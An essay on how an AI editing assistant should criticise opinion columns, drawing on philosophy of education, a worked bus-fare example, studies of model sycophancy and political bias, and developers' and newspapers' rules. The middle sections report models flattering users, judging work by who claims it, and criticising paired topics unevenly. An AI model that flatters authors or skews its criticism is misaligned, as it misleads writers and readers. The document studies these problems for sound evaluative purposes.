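An assistant that corrects facts needs a way to tell facts from contested claims. Philosophers of education similarly debate when teachers should try to persuade pupils that a claim is true and when they should set out the positions and let pupils decide.

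One option, the behavioural criterion, treats a question as open whenever people disagree about it. Michael Hand rejects this criterion because "it lets in too much", according to *Reading Task Controversial Issue* (2026), a study guide to his argument. Some people deny that the world is round, but no teacher should present its shape as an open question. An assistant that learned which questions were contested from online arguments would often treat settled questions as open.

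Political criteria are based on public life instead. In one version, teachers treat a question as settled if the community's shared values answer it, such as whether women should have the vote. In another, which Tillson attributes to Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, a question is open if it is actively disputed in real politics. Whether buses should be free would count as open under both. The second version works well for policies, but it would let a party reopen a factual question by campaigning on it.

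Hand defends an epistemic criterion, under which a question is open only if people can hold opposing views on it without going against reason. He argues that if teachers won't endorse claims that have decisive support, pupils will learn that evidence doesn't settle anything. He also argues that teachers who persuade pupils of claims that lack such support must be using something other than reason, which is indoctrination.

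Tillson accepts a version of the criterion but rejects both arguments. Against the first, he agrees with Warnick and Spencer Smith's *The Controversy Over Controversies* (2014) that a pupil whose teacher withholds an answer may conclude only that the teacher wants the class to work it out. Against the second, he says that evidence can make a belief reasonable without making disagreement unreasonable, so a teacher could persuade pupils by fair means even on an open question. An assistant could likewise steer an author using only good arguments.

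Tillson's own argument concerns claims with high stakes, like the link between smoking and cancer. He proposes treating a claim as settled when the relevant experts agree on it, because teachers can't assess most of the evidence themselves. Assistants are in a similar position, since what a model has learned about vaccines comes from what other people wrote. Tillson admits expert agreement can lag behind the truth. Darwin may have known evolution was true while other scientists still disagreed.

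Other critics doubt that any such rule can work. *The Epistemic Criterion* (2014), a reply to Hand, argues that he is too confident that reason can decide questions and that ethical concerns should count as well. Sætra (2019), in *Teaching Controversial Issues*, argues that the whole debate over criteria rests on false assumptions. Public-reason liberals would have teachers apply the epistemic test only within limits that politically reasonable citizens could accept, a position Tillson (2023) rejects in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*. That restriction might appeal to a company with customers on both sides, but the assistant could correct very little if either side could protect an error by refusing to accept a fact. Hand surveyed the objections in *Revisited* (2025) and still defends his criterion.

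The epistemic criterion is the best starting point for an editing assistant, provided the assistant applies it to individual claims instead of whole topics. Research might one day settle how many drivers would switch to free buses, but even if all transport economists agreed on the number, that wouldn't settle who ought to pay, because that question is outside their expertise.

Public anger is a poor guide to whether experts have settled a question. According to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, the philosopher Emily Robertson distinguishes disputes between experts and much of the public from disputes solely among experts. The supposed link between vaccines and autism belongs to the first group, so an assistant should correct a column that asserts it, however angry the public argument is. The second group includes disputes over technical estimates that hardly anyone outside the field argues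 about. An assistant that took public anger as the sign of an open question would leave the vaccine claim uncorrected, and might wrongly correct an author for citing one of two respectable estimates.

Tillson says he is much less sure what his criterion implies outside teaching, and the analogy with editing is imperfect. Most authors are adults who chose their assistant and can ignore it, so there is less reason to correct them for their own good. But a column also reaches readers who had no say in how its author wrote it, which adds a reason to tell the author about a false claim. The author can then decide whether to keep it, and the publisher can decide whether to print it.

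### "This is wrong" and "a critic will say this"

The wording of a comment should match how settled the point is. If the assistant writes "This is wrong," it should be able to support that with a source. "A critic will say this" is a prediction about readers, and it can be true even if the critic is mistaken. An author who hears that critics will ask about the lost income can answer them, ignore them or mention the cost in a sentence, without having to accept that the objection is good.

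Predictions of what critics will say are easy to misuse. "Critics may say that fares cover 14 per cent of costs" makes a fact from the accounts sound like an opinion. The assistant could also attribute its own opinions to critics, and the author would have no way of telling. The prediction should therefore be specific, such as "a council treasurer will ask what replaces the fares", so that the author can judge whether anyone would say it.

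Warnick and Spencer Smith suggest a middle course for teachers, "soft-directive" teaching, in which the teacher states a view, gives reasons and invites pupils to consider why it might be wrong. An assistant could do the same when an inference seems faulty, because it may have missed a step the author had in mind. Tillson objects that using this tone for everything would leave pupils as confident about how the dinosaurs died as about whether they existed. An assistant that was equally tentative about the accounts and the future of bus travel would make the same mistake.

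Another critic, Maughn Gregory, thinks teachers should focus on how pupils reach their beliefs rather than on the beliefs themselves. An assistant following this approach would only ask questions, such as "How do you know?" That would work well for forecasts, but it would be an annoying way to point out a wrong number when the assistant has the right one.

### One-sided columns and false balance

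False balance means presenting a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one as equally credible. Fisher and colleagues call this "both-sidesism" and list it among the drawbacks of presenting every reasonable view. They also point out that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so treating them alike can mean passing on worse information. An assistant would create false balance in its criticism if it invented a weakness in one column to match a real one in another.

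An assistant shouldn't treat one-sidedness in a column as a flaw. It can avoid false balance without requiring each author to be balanced, since opponents can write their own columns. If it told every author to acknowledge the other side, it would hold both sides to the same standard and probably flag them about equally often, but it would make every column milder.

For the same reason, a developer can't reuse a checklist for bias in an AI's own answers. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists several signs of such bias, including emphasising a policy's costs while ignoring its benefits. That would be a fault in an answer to a neutral question, but it is most of what a column against the policy is meant to do. Another sign, presenting an opponent's most extreme or embarrassing examples as typical, can mislead readers of a column too.

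An omission is a flaw when it makes something the author said misleading. "Pensioners pay £2 to ride into town" might be true before half past nine but misleading if they travel free for the rest of the day, and the assistant should tell the author so. The author doesn't have to mention that free buses might be crowded.

### Two columns about the same buses

Suppose one resident writes:

> Fares bring in less than a tenth of what our buses cost. If the council can pay for a new car park, it can pay for free buses. Drivers will leave their cars at home if we scrap the fares. Getting to work should be free, just as borrowing a library book is.

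Another resident replies:

> Fares cover 14 per cent of what our buses cost. If we scrap them, most new passengers will be people who used to walk. Somebody has to pay the drivers, and it should be the people who ride.

The accounts confirm the figure of 14 per cent. The first column therefore has a factual error, an invalid inference and an unsourced forecast, and the second has only an unsourced forecast. Each also has an obvious objection to answer. Readers of the first will ask what would replace the fares, and readers of the second will ask about passengers who can't afford them. That makes four possible comments on the first column and two on the second.

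In the first row of the table, both authors asked only for a spelling check. In the other rows, they asked for a full review. In every row, the assistant thinks the evidence generally favours keeping fares, and most local readers want free buses.

| Rule | Column for free buses | Column for fares |
|---|---|---|
| Criticise only on request | Nothing | Nothing |
| Equal totals | Two of the four comments | Both comments |
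| Equal standards | All four comments | Both comments |
| Flag more where the evidence is worse | All four, plus a complaint about the library comparison | The objection only |
| Press hardest on the favoured view | All four, plus a second objection | Both comments |

Under the first rule, the wrong figure goes to print. If both columns must get the same number of comments, the assistant has to withhold two from the first author or find two more complaints about the second column, perhaps that "somebody has to pay" is vague.

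The fourth rule leads the assistant to attack the library comparison, which mainly expresses a value, and to leave the claim about walkers unchallenged because the assistant already believes it. That claim may be correct, but readers will still have no source for it. In a town where most readers preferred fares, the fifth rule would send the extra objection to the other author, even though neither column had changed.

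Applying the same standard to both authors works best here. The assistant tells the first author that the figure in the accounts is 14 per cent and that the car park is a poor comparison. It uses the same words to ask each author for a source, and tells each what a critic will say. The first author can change "less than a tenth" to "about a seventh", drop the car park, look for evidence about drivers and keep the library. These changes leave the column's demand for free buses unqualified.

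If the two authors compare their comments, the first may wonder why the other got half as many. The assistant could reply that it would flag the same mistakes just as readily in a column for fares, but its developer would have to test whether it does.

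## How evenly models judge opposing arguments

A developer testing whether an assistant flags the same mistakes on both sides should look for two problems. One is *sycophancy*, or telling users what they seem to want to hear, for example by praising a weak draft. The other is finding more fault with one side's arguments. Each problem can hide the other, because the assistant may also flatter an author whose side it treats more harshly. Researchers have measured sycophancy many times but have hardly studied whether models treat one side more harshly.

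### The same text, liked and disliked

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems. They then repeated each request with an extra sentence, such as "I really like the argument" or "I did not write the argument", and had GPT-4 judge whether the new comments were more positive. The comments were generally more positive when the user claimed to like the work or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.

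Newer models still do this. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, repeated the test on GPT-5.4-mini, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested an "objective" version of the assistant, which was told to put accuracy before agreement and point out problems in the user's reasoning. The table shows how often the extra sentence made the feedback more positive, excluding ties. A sentence with no consistent effect would score about 50 per cent.

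| What the user added | Ordinary assistant | "Objective" assistant |
|---|---|---|
| "I really like" the work | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| "I wrote" it | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| "I did not write" it | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| "I really dislike" it | 2.2% | 7.1% |

These percentages show that the instruction worked much better against flattery than against harshness, since even the objective assistant nearly always became more negative about work the user disliked. But they combine arguments with poems and maths, and they don't measure how much kinder the feedback became or whether it left out real flaws.

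This could mislead a columnist who tries to check an assistant for bias. Suppose the resident who wants free buses submits their own column, then pastes in the reply defending fares and calls it annoying. The assistant may criticise the reply more harshly and seem to favour free buses, when it is only responding to the user's cues. A defender of fares who did the same would get the opposite impression.

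Models also praise opinions more freely than answers they can check. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, compared the praise in a response with the praise the user had earned. In their formula, the earned praise W depends on how far the quality of the contribution, V, exceeds what one would expect from that person, E:

W = α × σ(β₀ + β₁(V − E))

Here σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the other constants come from human judgements of which praise was excessive. A five-year-old who solves a simple sum therefore deserves more praise than an engineer who solves the same one. If the model's praise is P, the excess is P − W, or zero if the model praised less than the user deserved. The researchers compute the excess separately for praise of the person, the process and the result, then combine the three.

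Overall, 12.0 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses contained excessive praise, compared with 15.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 32.3 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Flash. On moral reasoning, the rates were 41.9, 53.9 and 67.7 per cent respectively. On economics questions with a correct answer, Claude's rate was 1.3 per cent. In one case, a user playing a therapist justified a moral choice by saying "being there seems better than walking away", and Claude said most people would not reach that answer naturally.

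An opinion column is closer to moral reasoning than to an economics exam, so columnists should probably expect the higher rates. It is also harder to say how much praise is too much for a moral argument. Two experienced schoolteachers who judged the responses agreed with each other at 0.58, where 1 is perfect, and with the researchers at about 0.45. An assistant can also call a draft brilliant and still list everything wrong with it, so praise doesn't show that it withheld criticism.

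Models evidently don't flatter as much when asked for feedback on a student's draft as when a user says "I really like this". *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) compared feedback from six models with a teacher's in three writing courses. Praise made up about 42 per cent of the teacher's comments on stronger students' work and 27 per cent on weaker students'. One model, prompted without examples, made 286 suggestions for elaboration on the stronger students' work and gave no praise.

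### Why training on approval produces flattery

Developers train assistants partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 of these choices from a data set that Anthropic had used. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature mattered, using

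probability that people prefer answer A = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B does and 0 if they are equal, and each α is the weight of that feature. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of what people preferred. No single feature changed the probability that people preferred an answer by more than about six percentage points, so they might choose an answer that agrees with the user over an otherwise identical one 56 times out of 100. That advantage is small, but training applies it repeatedly. People also preferred truthful answers, all else being equal, so seeking their approval encourages an assistant both to agree with users and to tell the truth.

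A reward model trained on such choices can learn to favour flattery. Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions to test the reward model used in training Claude 2. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45 per cent of the time. This suggests that "your car park comparison is wrong" would score worse in training than the same criticism with a reason.

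Claude 2's feedback became more flattering as training against this reward model continued. But its feedback was already flattering when that stage began, so earlier training on human text and example answers must have contributed too.

Users still seem to reward agreement. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with different versions of GPT-5.4-mini, including an ordinary assistant and one instructed to be objective. On five-point scales, people rated the objective assistant 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. They lost confidence in their opinion in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the objective assistant and 3.6 per cent with the ordinary one. The instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its readiness to disagree, so people may have disliked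 its manner more than its criticism. If so, a developer could make the assistant gentler without making it less critical.

Another 198 people wrote two complaint emails, got feedback from one of the assistants and revised. Those with the objective assistant added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for those with the ordinary one, but another model's scores showed no detectable difference in the quality of the final emails. This is only weak evidence that flattery is harmless to a columnist, because an email about the wrong headphones needs little argument and so leaves a tougher critic less to improve.

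### Essays that differ only in their politics

The most direct way to test whether a model criticises one side more harshly is to give it pairs of essays that match except for the side they argue. No published experiment appears to have done this with complete opinion essays. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) used a similar method. It had models comment on 600 persuasive school essays and changed only the description of the student, for example from "White" to "Black". But the essays were about community service and a landform on Mars, and the study did not vary the side each essay took.

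Developers' published tests mostly examine how models answer questions. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, for example, describes prompts that range from neutral questions to emotionally charged ones from either side. Whether a model passes such a test doesn't establish whether it would treat two opposing drafts equally.

The closest evidence on criticism comes from *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, in which researchers at the Center for AI Safety gave models the same request about paired topics, such as socialism and capitalism. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it wrote a critique under ten headings and mostly blamed the religion itself. When they asked about Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack", offered narrower criticisms and blamed extremist movements and patriarchal interpretations.

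Another model compared the framing in each pair of responses and rated it as unbiased, slightly biased or frequently biased. The researchers averaged these ratings into a percentage score, with higher scores meaning more even treatment. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5 per cent. Among the leading models, Grok 4.1 Fast scored highest, at 47.4 per cent, and Grok 4.3, from the same developer, scored lowest, at 25.2 per cent.

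Those scores cover requests to defend topics as well as to criticise them, and they measure how uneven models are but not which side they favour. A model asked to attack a religion also has to come up with the criticisms itself, whereas a model reviewing a draft has a text to check. The results are a good reason to test assistants for uneven criticism, but a conservative or liberal columnist can't use them to predict how an assistant will treat a draft.

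Some differences between paired responses also have causes other than bias. In *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations*, Han (2026) asked models to explain situations that differed only in the group involved, such as a Black or a White employee who is often interrupted in meetings. Han then replaced the groups with descriptions of their roles, and separately supplied evidence for or against the explanation. For GPT-5.1, the apparent difference remained stable in 20 of 32 sets of prompts but became less stable in the other 12, where a simple comparison would have overstated it. A defender of free buses and a defender of fares might likewise get different comments because their proposals have different practical problems.

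Results also depend on the judge. In Han's study, three scoring methods gave average differences of 0.94, 0.66 and 0.34 for GPT-5.1's responses to the original pairs. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a similar disagreement. Claude marked pairs as uneven when both answers were helpful but one had noticeably better evidence or a deeper argument, while another model apparently gave these differences less weight. An experiment on essays would need human judges, or at least several different models, before anyone could trust the size of its result.

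### When a model knows who is asking

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models from American, Chinese and French companies wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics and then rated how far they agreed with each one. When the models didn't know the source, their ratings differed little on average, with agreement above 90 per cent for every combination of writer and judge. Some topics, such as Taiwan's sovereignty, still divided them.

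This suggests that models from different countries judge political statements more alike than their reputations imply. It doesn't show that they are fair to both sides, because models that share a bias would also agree with one another. The models wrote the statements themselves and may mostly have written views they all favoured. On healthcare, for instance, all four supported universal access.

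Identifying the author reduced some of this agreement. All four models gave lower ratings when statements were attributed to "a person from China", and DeepSeek's average fell by about 6 points. DeepSeek rated one statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85 per cent when it was attributed to "a person" and at 0 when attributed to a person from China. The explanation it generated was that a Chinese person would be expected to hold the official position.

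An author's party can also affect a model's judgment. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) found that models' accuracy in separating true political statements from false ones changed when researchers added the speaker's party. This is the closest published work to a measure of how well models detect flaws on each side, but it varies the party label on a statement, not the argument. An assistant that reads a columnist's biography before the column might make the same kind of error.

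Sycophancy makes political bias harder to detect. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models changed their political answers when told who was asking. Their answers moved right by 0.060 to 0.092 on the study's scale for a conservative Republican, but left by only 0.003 to 0.017 for a progressive. One explanation is that the models were already answering as if to a progressive. When asked which answer an unidentified user wanted to hear, most chose the one associated with Democrats.

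Telling an assistant that the user wrote a column can hide its bias from a tester. Suppose an assistant that knows nothing about the author catches 80 per cent of the flaws in columns defending bus fares and 60 per cent in columns for free buses. If the tester introduces each column with "I wrote this", and the assistant softens its criticism only for defenders of fares, it might catch 60 per cent on both sides. The tester would find no bias, but an editor who submitted both columns without comment would get uneven criticism.

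### Why stated opinions are a poor guide

Models that lean left on questionnaires are not necessarily harsher on conservative drafts. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found that models agreed most with left-wing Swiss parties on an abstract questionnaire, but were closest to parties in the centre when asked to vote on actual Swiss referendums. Two of them voted no on between 83 and 94 per cent of proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. If a questionnaire doesn't predict how a model votes, it is unlikely to predict how many unsupported forecasts the model will flag in a column.

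Reward models score text, so evidence from them is a little closer to the question. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) reports that reward models gave higher scores to left-leaning statements than to matched right-leaning ones. The researchers then trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, and found the same lean in 11 of 12 cases. This lean could affect an assistant trained against such scores. But the statements were short and gave a position without a full argument, so a lower score doesn't show that the reward model detected a flaw or would detect more flaws in that side's essays.

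*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated several studies of *motivated reasoning*, which is judging evidence by whether one likes its conclusion, with models in place of people. In the studies that asked about the strength of arguments for and against a policy, most of the models could not reliably tell strong arguments from weak ones. A model with that problem might treat both sides equally and still give neither side much useful criticism.

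### Reviews of scientific papers

AI reviews of scientific papers provide larger samples, but they don't involve opposing political sides. Abdulhai and colleagues, whose experiments with student essays are described above, also studied reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. A commercial detector classed about 21 per cent of the 75,000 reviews as AI-generated, which the conference prohibited. They selected roughly 9,000 papers that had one review written entirely by a person and one written entirely by AI, so both groups of reviewers had judged the same papers.

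The AI-written reviews gave higher scores than the human ones. The abstract gives the gap as a full point, but the averages in the results are 4.43 for AI and 4.13 for people, a gap of 0.3. Human reviews were also 32 per cent more likely than AI reviews to mention clarity as a strength and 58 per cent more likely to mention it as a weakness, while AI reviews were 136 per cent more likely to discuss reproducibility.

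The models may not be the only cause of the higher scores. A reviewer who breaks the rules to save time may also be less inclined to reject a paper, and may have chosen the score personally. And scoring every paper generously would not favour a side. The difference in criteria could matter more for op-eds. If an assistant gave less weight to clarity and more to evidence that others can check, it would challenge a resident who argues from twenty years of waiting for buses more than one who quotes the council's accounts. It would then treat the two sides unevenly whenever one relied more on personal experience.

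Other studies of the same kind of work are partly encouraging. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compared newer models with human reviewers on 504 papers from ICLR 2026. It measured agreement as 1 minus the gap between a reviewer's score and the average score of the other human reviewers, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.882 and GPT-5.5 reached 0.811, compared with 0.835 for a typical human reviewer. However, a reviewer who gave every paper a middling score could also do well on this measure. A harder test was whether Claude scored accepted papers above rejected ones. It did so in 71 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

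Agreement on scores can also hide missing criticisms. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) lists 514 essential concerns that human reviewers had raised. A GPT model's reviews covered 46 per cent of them, and those from Llama and Qwen models covered 22 and 26 per cent. But a separate model rated the quality of the GPT and Qwen reviews well above that of the human ones. An author who receives a fluent, well-organised critique of a column has little reason to suspect that it has missed the most important objection.

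### Thirteen thousand student essays

School essays are closer to op-eds than research papers are, and a study by the testing organisation ETS found that GPT-4o graded them more harshly than experts did. FutureEd's *New Evidence Affirms Teachers Should Go Slow Using AI to Grade Essays* describes how two ETS researchers had GPT-4o grade 13,121 argumentative essays by American students aged roughly 13 to 18, on questions such as whether to allow phones in school. On a scale of 1 to 6, GPT-4o's average mark was 2.8, compared with 3.7 from the experts who had already graded the essays. It gave the top mark to three essays, compared with the experts' 732.

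GPT-4o marked Asian American students about 1.1 points lower than the experts had, compared with 0.9 for White, Black and Hispanic students. The model was not given the students' ethnicity, so the extra penalty must have come from something in the essays.

One possible cause is that GPT-4o almost never awarded a 6. Asian American students wrote the strongest essays on average, so this would have lowered their scores the most. The researchers did not establish the cause, but the same thing could happen with political columns. If one side's columns were better written, a grader that rarely gave top marks would mark that side down more, even if its views had no effect on the score.

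Style could have a similar effect. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two models marked essays down for informal language and non-native phrasing, but did so much less for maths answers. The models' scores correlated weakly with human scores, at 0.32 and 0.34. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), open-weight models agreed moderately well with people on overall scores but were consistently harsher on grammar. If academics mostly wrote for one side of a dispute and local residents for the other, a model could therefore mark the two sides unevenly even if it had no political lean.

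None of these grading studies compared scores for essays on opposing sides. ETS's data might allow that comparison, since students presumably argued both for and against phones in school, but their essays would differ in quality as well as position. GPT-4o is also an old model, and the researchers showed it no graded examples, which might have made it less harsh. The studies also tested grades rather than comments, and an assistant that grades a column harshly might still list its flaws accurately.

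### How human judges compare

Direct experiments on people are much older. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave students who supported or opposed the death penalty two invented studies, one suggesting that it deterred murder and the other that it didn't. Students on both sides found the study that supported their own view more convincing and better conducted. The researchers had paired each method with opposite conclusions for different groups, so the quality of the studies couldn't explain the difference.

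Expertise doesn't remove this bias. In a 1977 study, Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers manuscripts with identical methods but different results. Reviewers judged the manuscript more harshly when its results contradicted their own theoretical position. Like opinion editors, they had to assess an argument on a subject they already had views about.

*Prestige over merit* (2025) also cites evidence that an author's institution, gender and race can affect human peer review. Models share some of this bias. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025), three of four models favoured well-known economists and all four favoured authors from prominent institutions such as MIT, even when the papers were of equal quality. Removing the author's name before asking for criticism would help with both human and AI reviewers.

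A model may still influence criticism that reaches the author through another person. In a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, also cited in *Prestige over merit*, 27 per cent of reviewers who received AI feedback on their reviews updated them. An opinion editor who reads a model's comments before forming a view could similarly pass on the model's blind spots along with their own.

The human experiments show that people favour arguments they agree with, but nobody has tested models in the same way, using two versions of one argument that reach opposite conclusions. Until a newspaper gives such a pair to both its editors and its software, it has no good reason to assume that either is more even-handed.

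## What developers, publishers and governments require

Until someone runs that comparison, authors and editors have to rely on written rules for how assistants should behave. Developers publish rules for their models, newspapers have rules for contributors, and governments are starting to write their own. Few of these rules deal directly with editing an opinion piece, so it helps to apply them to an example.

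Suppose the resident who wants free buses adds the sentence "Seven in ten residents want free buses" to their deliberately one-sided column and asks an assistant to polish it. The figure comes from a real poll, but the poll ran on a campaign group's website, where supporters were the most likely to vote, so it is weak evidence of what residents think.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the heading "Don't have an agenda", OpenAI forbids models to steer users in pursuit of their own agenda, and counts selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as steering. An assistant that deliberately softened columns in favour of free buses would break this rule. The rule may not cover unintended shifts, such as the one towards gun control that Tsirtsis and colleagues measured.

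OpenAI also wants its models to take an objective point of view by default. On disputed topics they should present the strongest arguments for each position and avoid subjective terms unless they are quoting someone. This makes sense for answering questions, but an assistant that edited this way would add the case for fares to the resident's column. OpenAI apparently doesn't want that. It exempts creative work from the default and lists a persuasive speech for an election candidate as a request the model should fulfil, so a one-sided column should be acceptable too.

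The difference between answering and editing matters most for loaded language. Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* discusses an OpenAI test question about why "we" are funding "racist border militarization". OpenAI wants a balanced answer that doesn't adopt the user's framing. But if that phrase appeared in a column, adopting the author's framing would be part of the editor's job, and deleting "racist" would change the author's position.

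The Spec's rule against overstepping is more useful for editing. When a user asks a model to transform a text, for example by translating or reformatting it, the model should change only what the user asked it to change. The rule covers accidental changes as well as deliberate ones. But a request to "polish" a text doesn't specify which aspects the author wants changed. A separate passage on safety lets models paraphrase or correct restricted material, such as private information, provided they add no new restricted material. It doesn't limit what a model may do to an ordinary column.

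OpenAI allows political persuasion aimed at a broad audience but not messages designed to manipulate particular people or groups. For example, it wants models to refuse requests for posts that stir anti-government sentiment among young British adults by stressing their economic anxieties. A columnist could accidentally ask for something similar. "Make this more persuasive" should be fine, but a model might refuse "make this play on young renters' money worries", even if the column is for a student newspaper.

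The same restriction affects criticism. In another example, a 41-year-old father of two asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. OpenAI wants the model to offer general arguments for the other candidate without tailoring them to him, because otherwise people could get targeted propaganda by pretending to be the person they want to target. An author who asks for objections to a political column may therefore get fairly generic ones.

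OpenAI's fairness rule comes close to requiring equal standards. OpenAI tells models to apply "the same reasoning and standards across similar situations", and gives the example of a proof of Pythagoras' theorem that should get the same mark whether Mike or Maria wrote it. Only the author's name changes in that example. Two columns on opposite sides of a question also differ in content, and the rule doesn't settle whether they are similar enough to deserve the same criticism.

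### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI replaced that edition on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new edition as organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

One new passage is about an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model can raise that possibility, but it should leave the choice to them rather than act on a guess about how they will feel. The same reasoning works well for an angry column. An assistant could warn the resident that an insult will put off the council, but it should leave the insult in unless the resident agrees to remove it.

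According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company clarified in an earlier update, in August, how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". That could support adding a note about the poll, although a premise in a user's question is not quite the same as a statistic in a user's draft. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the October edition have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. A one-sided column that cites a real but weak statistic would have been a better test.

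OpenAI lets users and developers override its models' default objectivity. A newspaper that built a coach like Ember on these models could probably have it follow the paper's political line. But OpenAI promises in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it will never use system messages (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to "intentionally compromise objectivity" in ChatGPT. Like the rule about agendas, this promise covers only deliberate bias.

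Written rules also take effect unevenly. On the day OpenAI published the new edition, it changed GPT-6 in ChatGPT to flatter users less. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) shows that the change applied to users on the free and cheaper Go plans, but not to the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans. A columnist on one of the more expensive plans may therefore have received more flattering feedback than one using ChatGPT for free.

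### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. On political questions, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones and generally keep its opinions on divisive topics to itself. It also wants Claude to be able to make the strongest case for positions it doesn't hold, but to avoid false balance where the evidence is clear.

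Anthropic doesn't count persuasive writing that a user has requested as lying, so Claude can polish the resident's column without adding the case for fares. Anthropic also wants Claude to volunteer information that the user would probably want, so Claude has reason to tell the resident who the poll's respondents were. A columnist would rather find that out before publication than from a reader's letter.

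The preference for neutral terms is riskier. Anthropic wrote it for Claude's own statements, but an assistant that applied it when editing might replace "unborn child" with "fetus" in a column against abortion. Both companies should state that these defaults don't apply to the author's words.

xAI takes a different approach for at least one feature. It has published the actual instructions behind X's "Explain this post" button, which explains posts and doesn't edit them. Publication let Tsirtsis and colleagues trace the button's bias to a single line. Nobody can check a general promise of objectivity in that way, though published instructions can't reveal a bias that comes from training.

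### Newspapers after Druckenmiller

Newspapers mostly regulate who wrote the words. The *Wall Street Journal* is an exception, and it explained why after Stanley Druckenmiller admitted using AI for an op-ed it had published. He told a reporter that he now writes everything with AI, for the same reason that he uses a calculator for maths. The comparison is imperfect because an assistant asked to improve a column has to choose among many versions, some of which make a different argument, whereas a calculator gives everyone the same answer.

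In a statement printed in Kennedy's *AI commentaries are an abomination* (2026), the *Journal* sets two conditions for contributors: the piece must reflect the author's "original argument", and the author must have the standing and credibility to make it. The newspaper added that it had known Druckenmiller for years and that nobody could doubt the opinion was genuine. Semafor's *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026) calls the *Journal*'s decision a "precedent-setting moment".

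Other newspapers have not followed the precedent. Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, asked opinion editors at 24 prominent American papers whether they would accept AI-written op-eds, and none of those who replied would. Abu-Fadel (2026) summarises the answers in *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*. According to a note at the end, an AI drafted that article and a human edited it.

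The editors differ on how much AI help they allow. *USA Today* accepts it only for basic spelling and grammar checks. The *Los Angeles Times* lets outside contributors use AI for research and reporting but not to generate text. Chris Jones of the *Chicago Tribune* wants opinions "crafted and honed by humans", which seems to rule out AI polishing. Helen Jung of the *Oregonian* finds a ban on AI polishing hard to justify, because newspapers already publish op-eds that communications staff write or heavily edit for executives and officials. Jung would still refuse a piece if AI had generated the argument or the draft.

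Applied to the resident's request, the rules look roughly like this.

| Whose rules | Can AI polish the column? | What happens to the poll figure? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | It stays, probably with a note to the author |
| Anthropic | Yes | It stays, and Claude tells the author about the poll |
| *Wall Street Journal* | Yes, if the argument is the author's own | The author and editor decide |
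| *Los Angeles Times* | No, if the polish generates new text | The author can use AI to research it |
| *USA Today* | Only spelling and grammar | AI can't comment on it |
| *Chicago Tribune* | Apparently not | A human has to catch it |

The strictest rules protect the resident's position by stopping an assistant from rewriting the resident's sentences. But they also stop it from warning that the poll is weak, which is the most useful help it could offer. The *Los Angeles Times* rule allows too much, because an author could write every word and still take the whole argument from research that an AI had selected.

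The *Journal*'s test is closer to what matters in an opinion piece, but it is hard to apply to strangers. An editor who has known a billionaire investor for years can judge whether a piece sounds like him, but has no such knowledge of a first-time contributor. Asking the contributor to confirm that the opinion is genuine wouldn't help much, because authors often approve text that misrepresents them.

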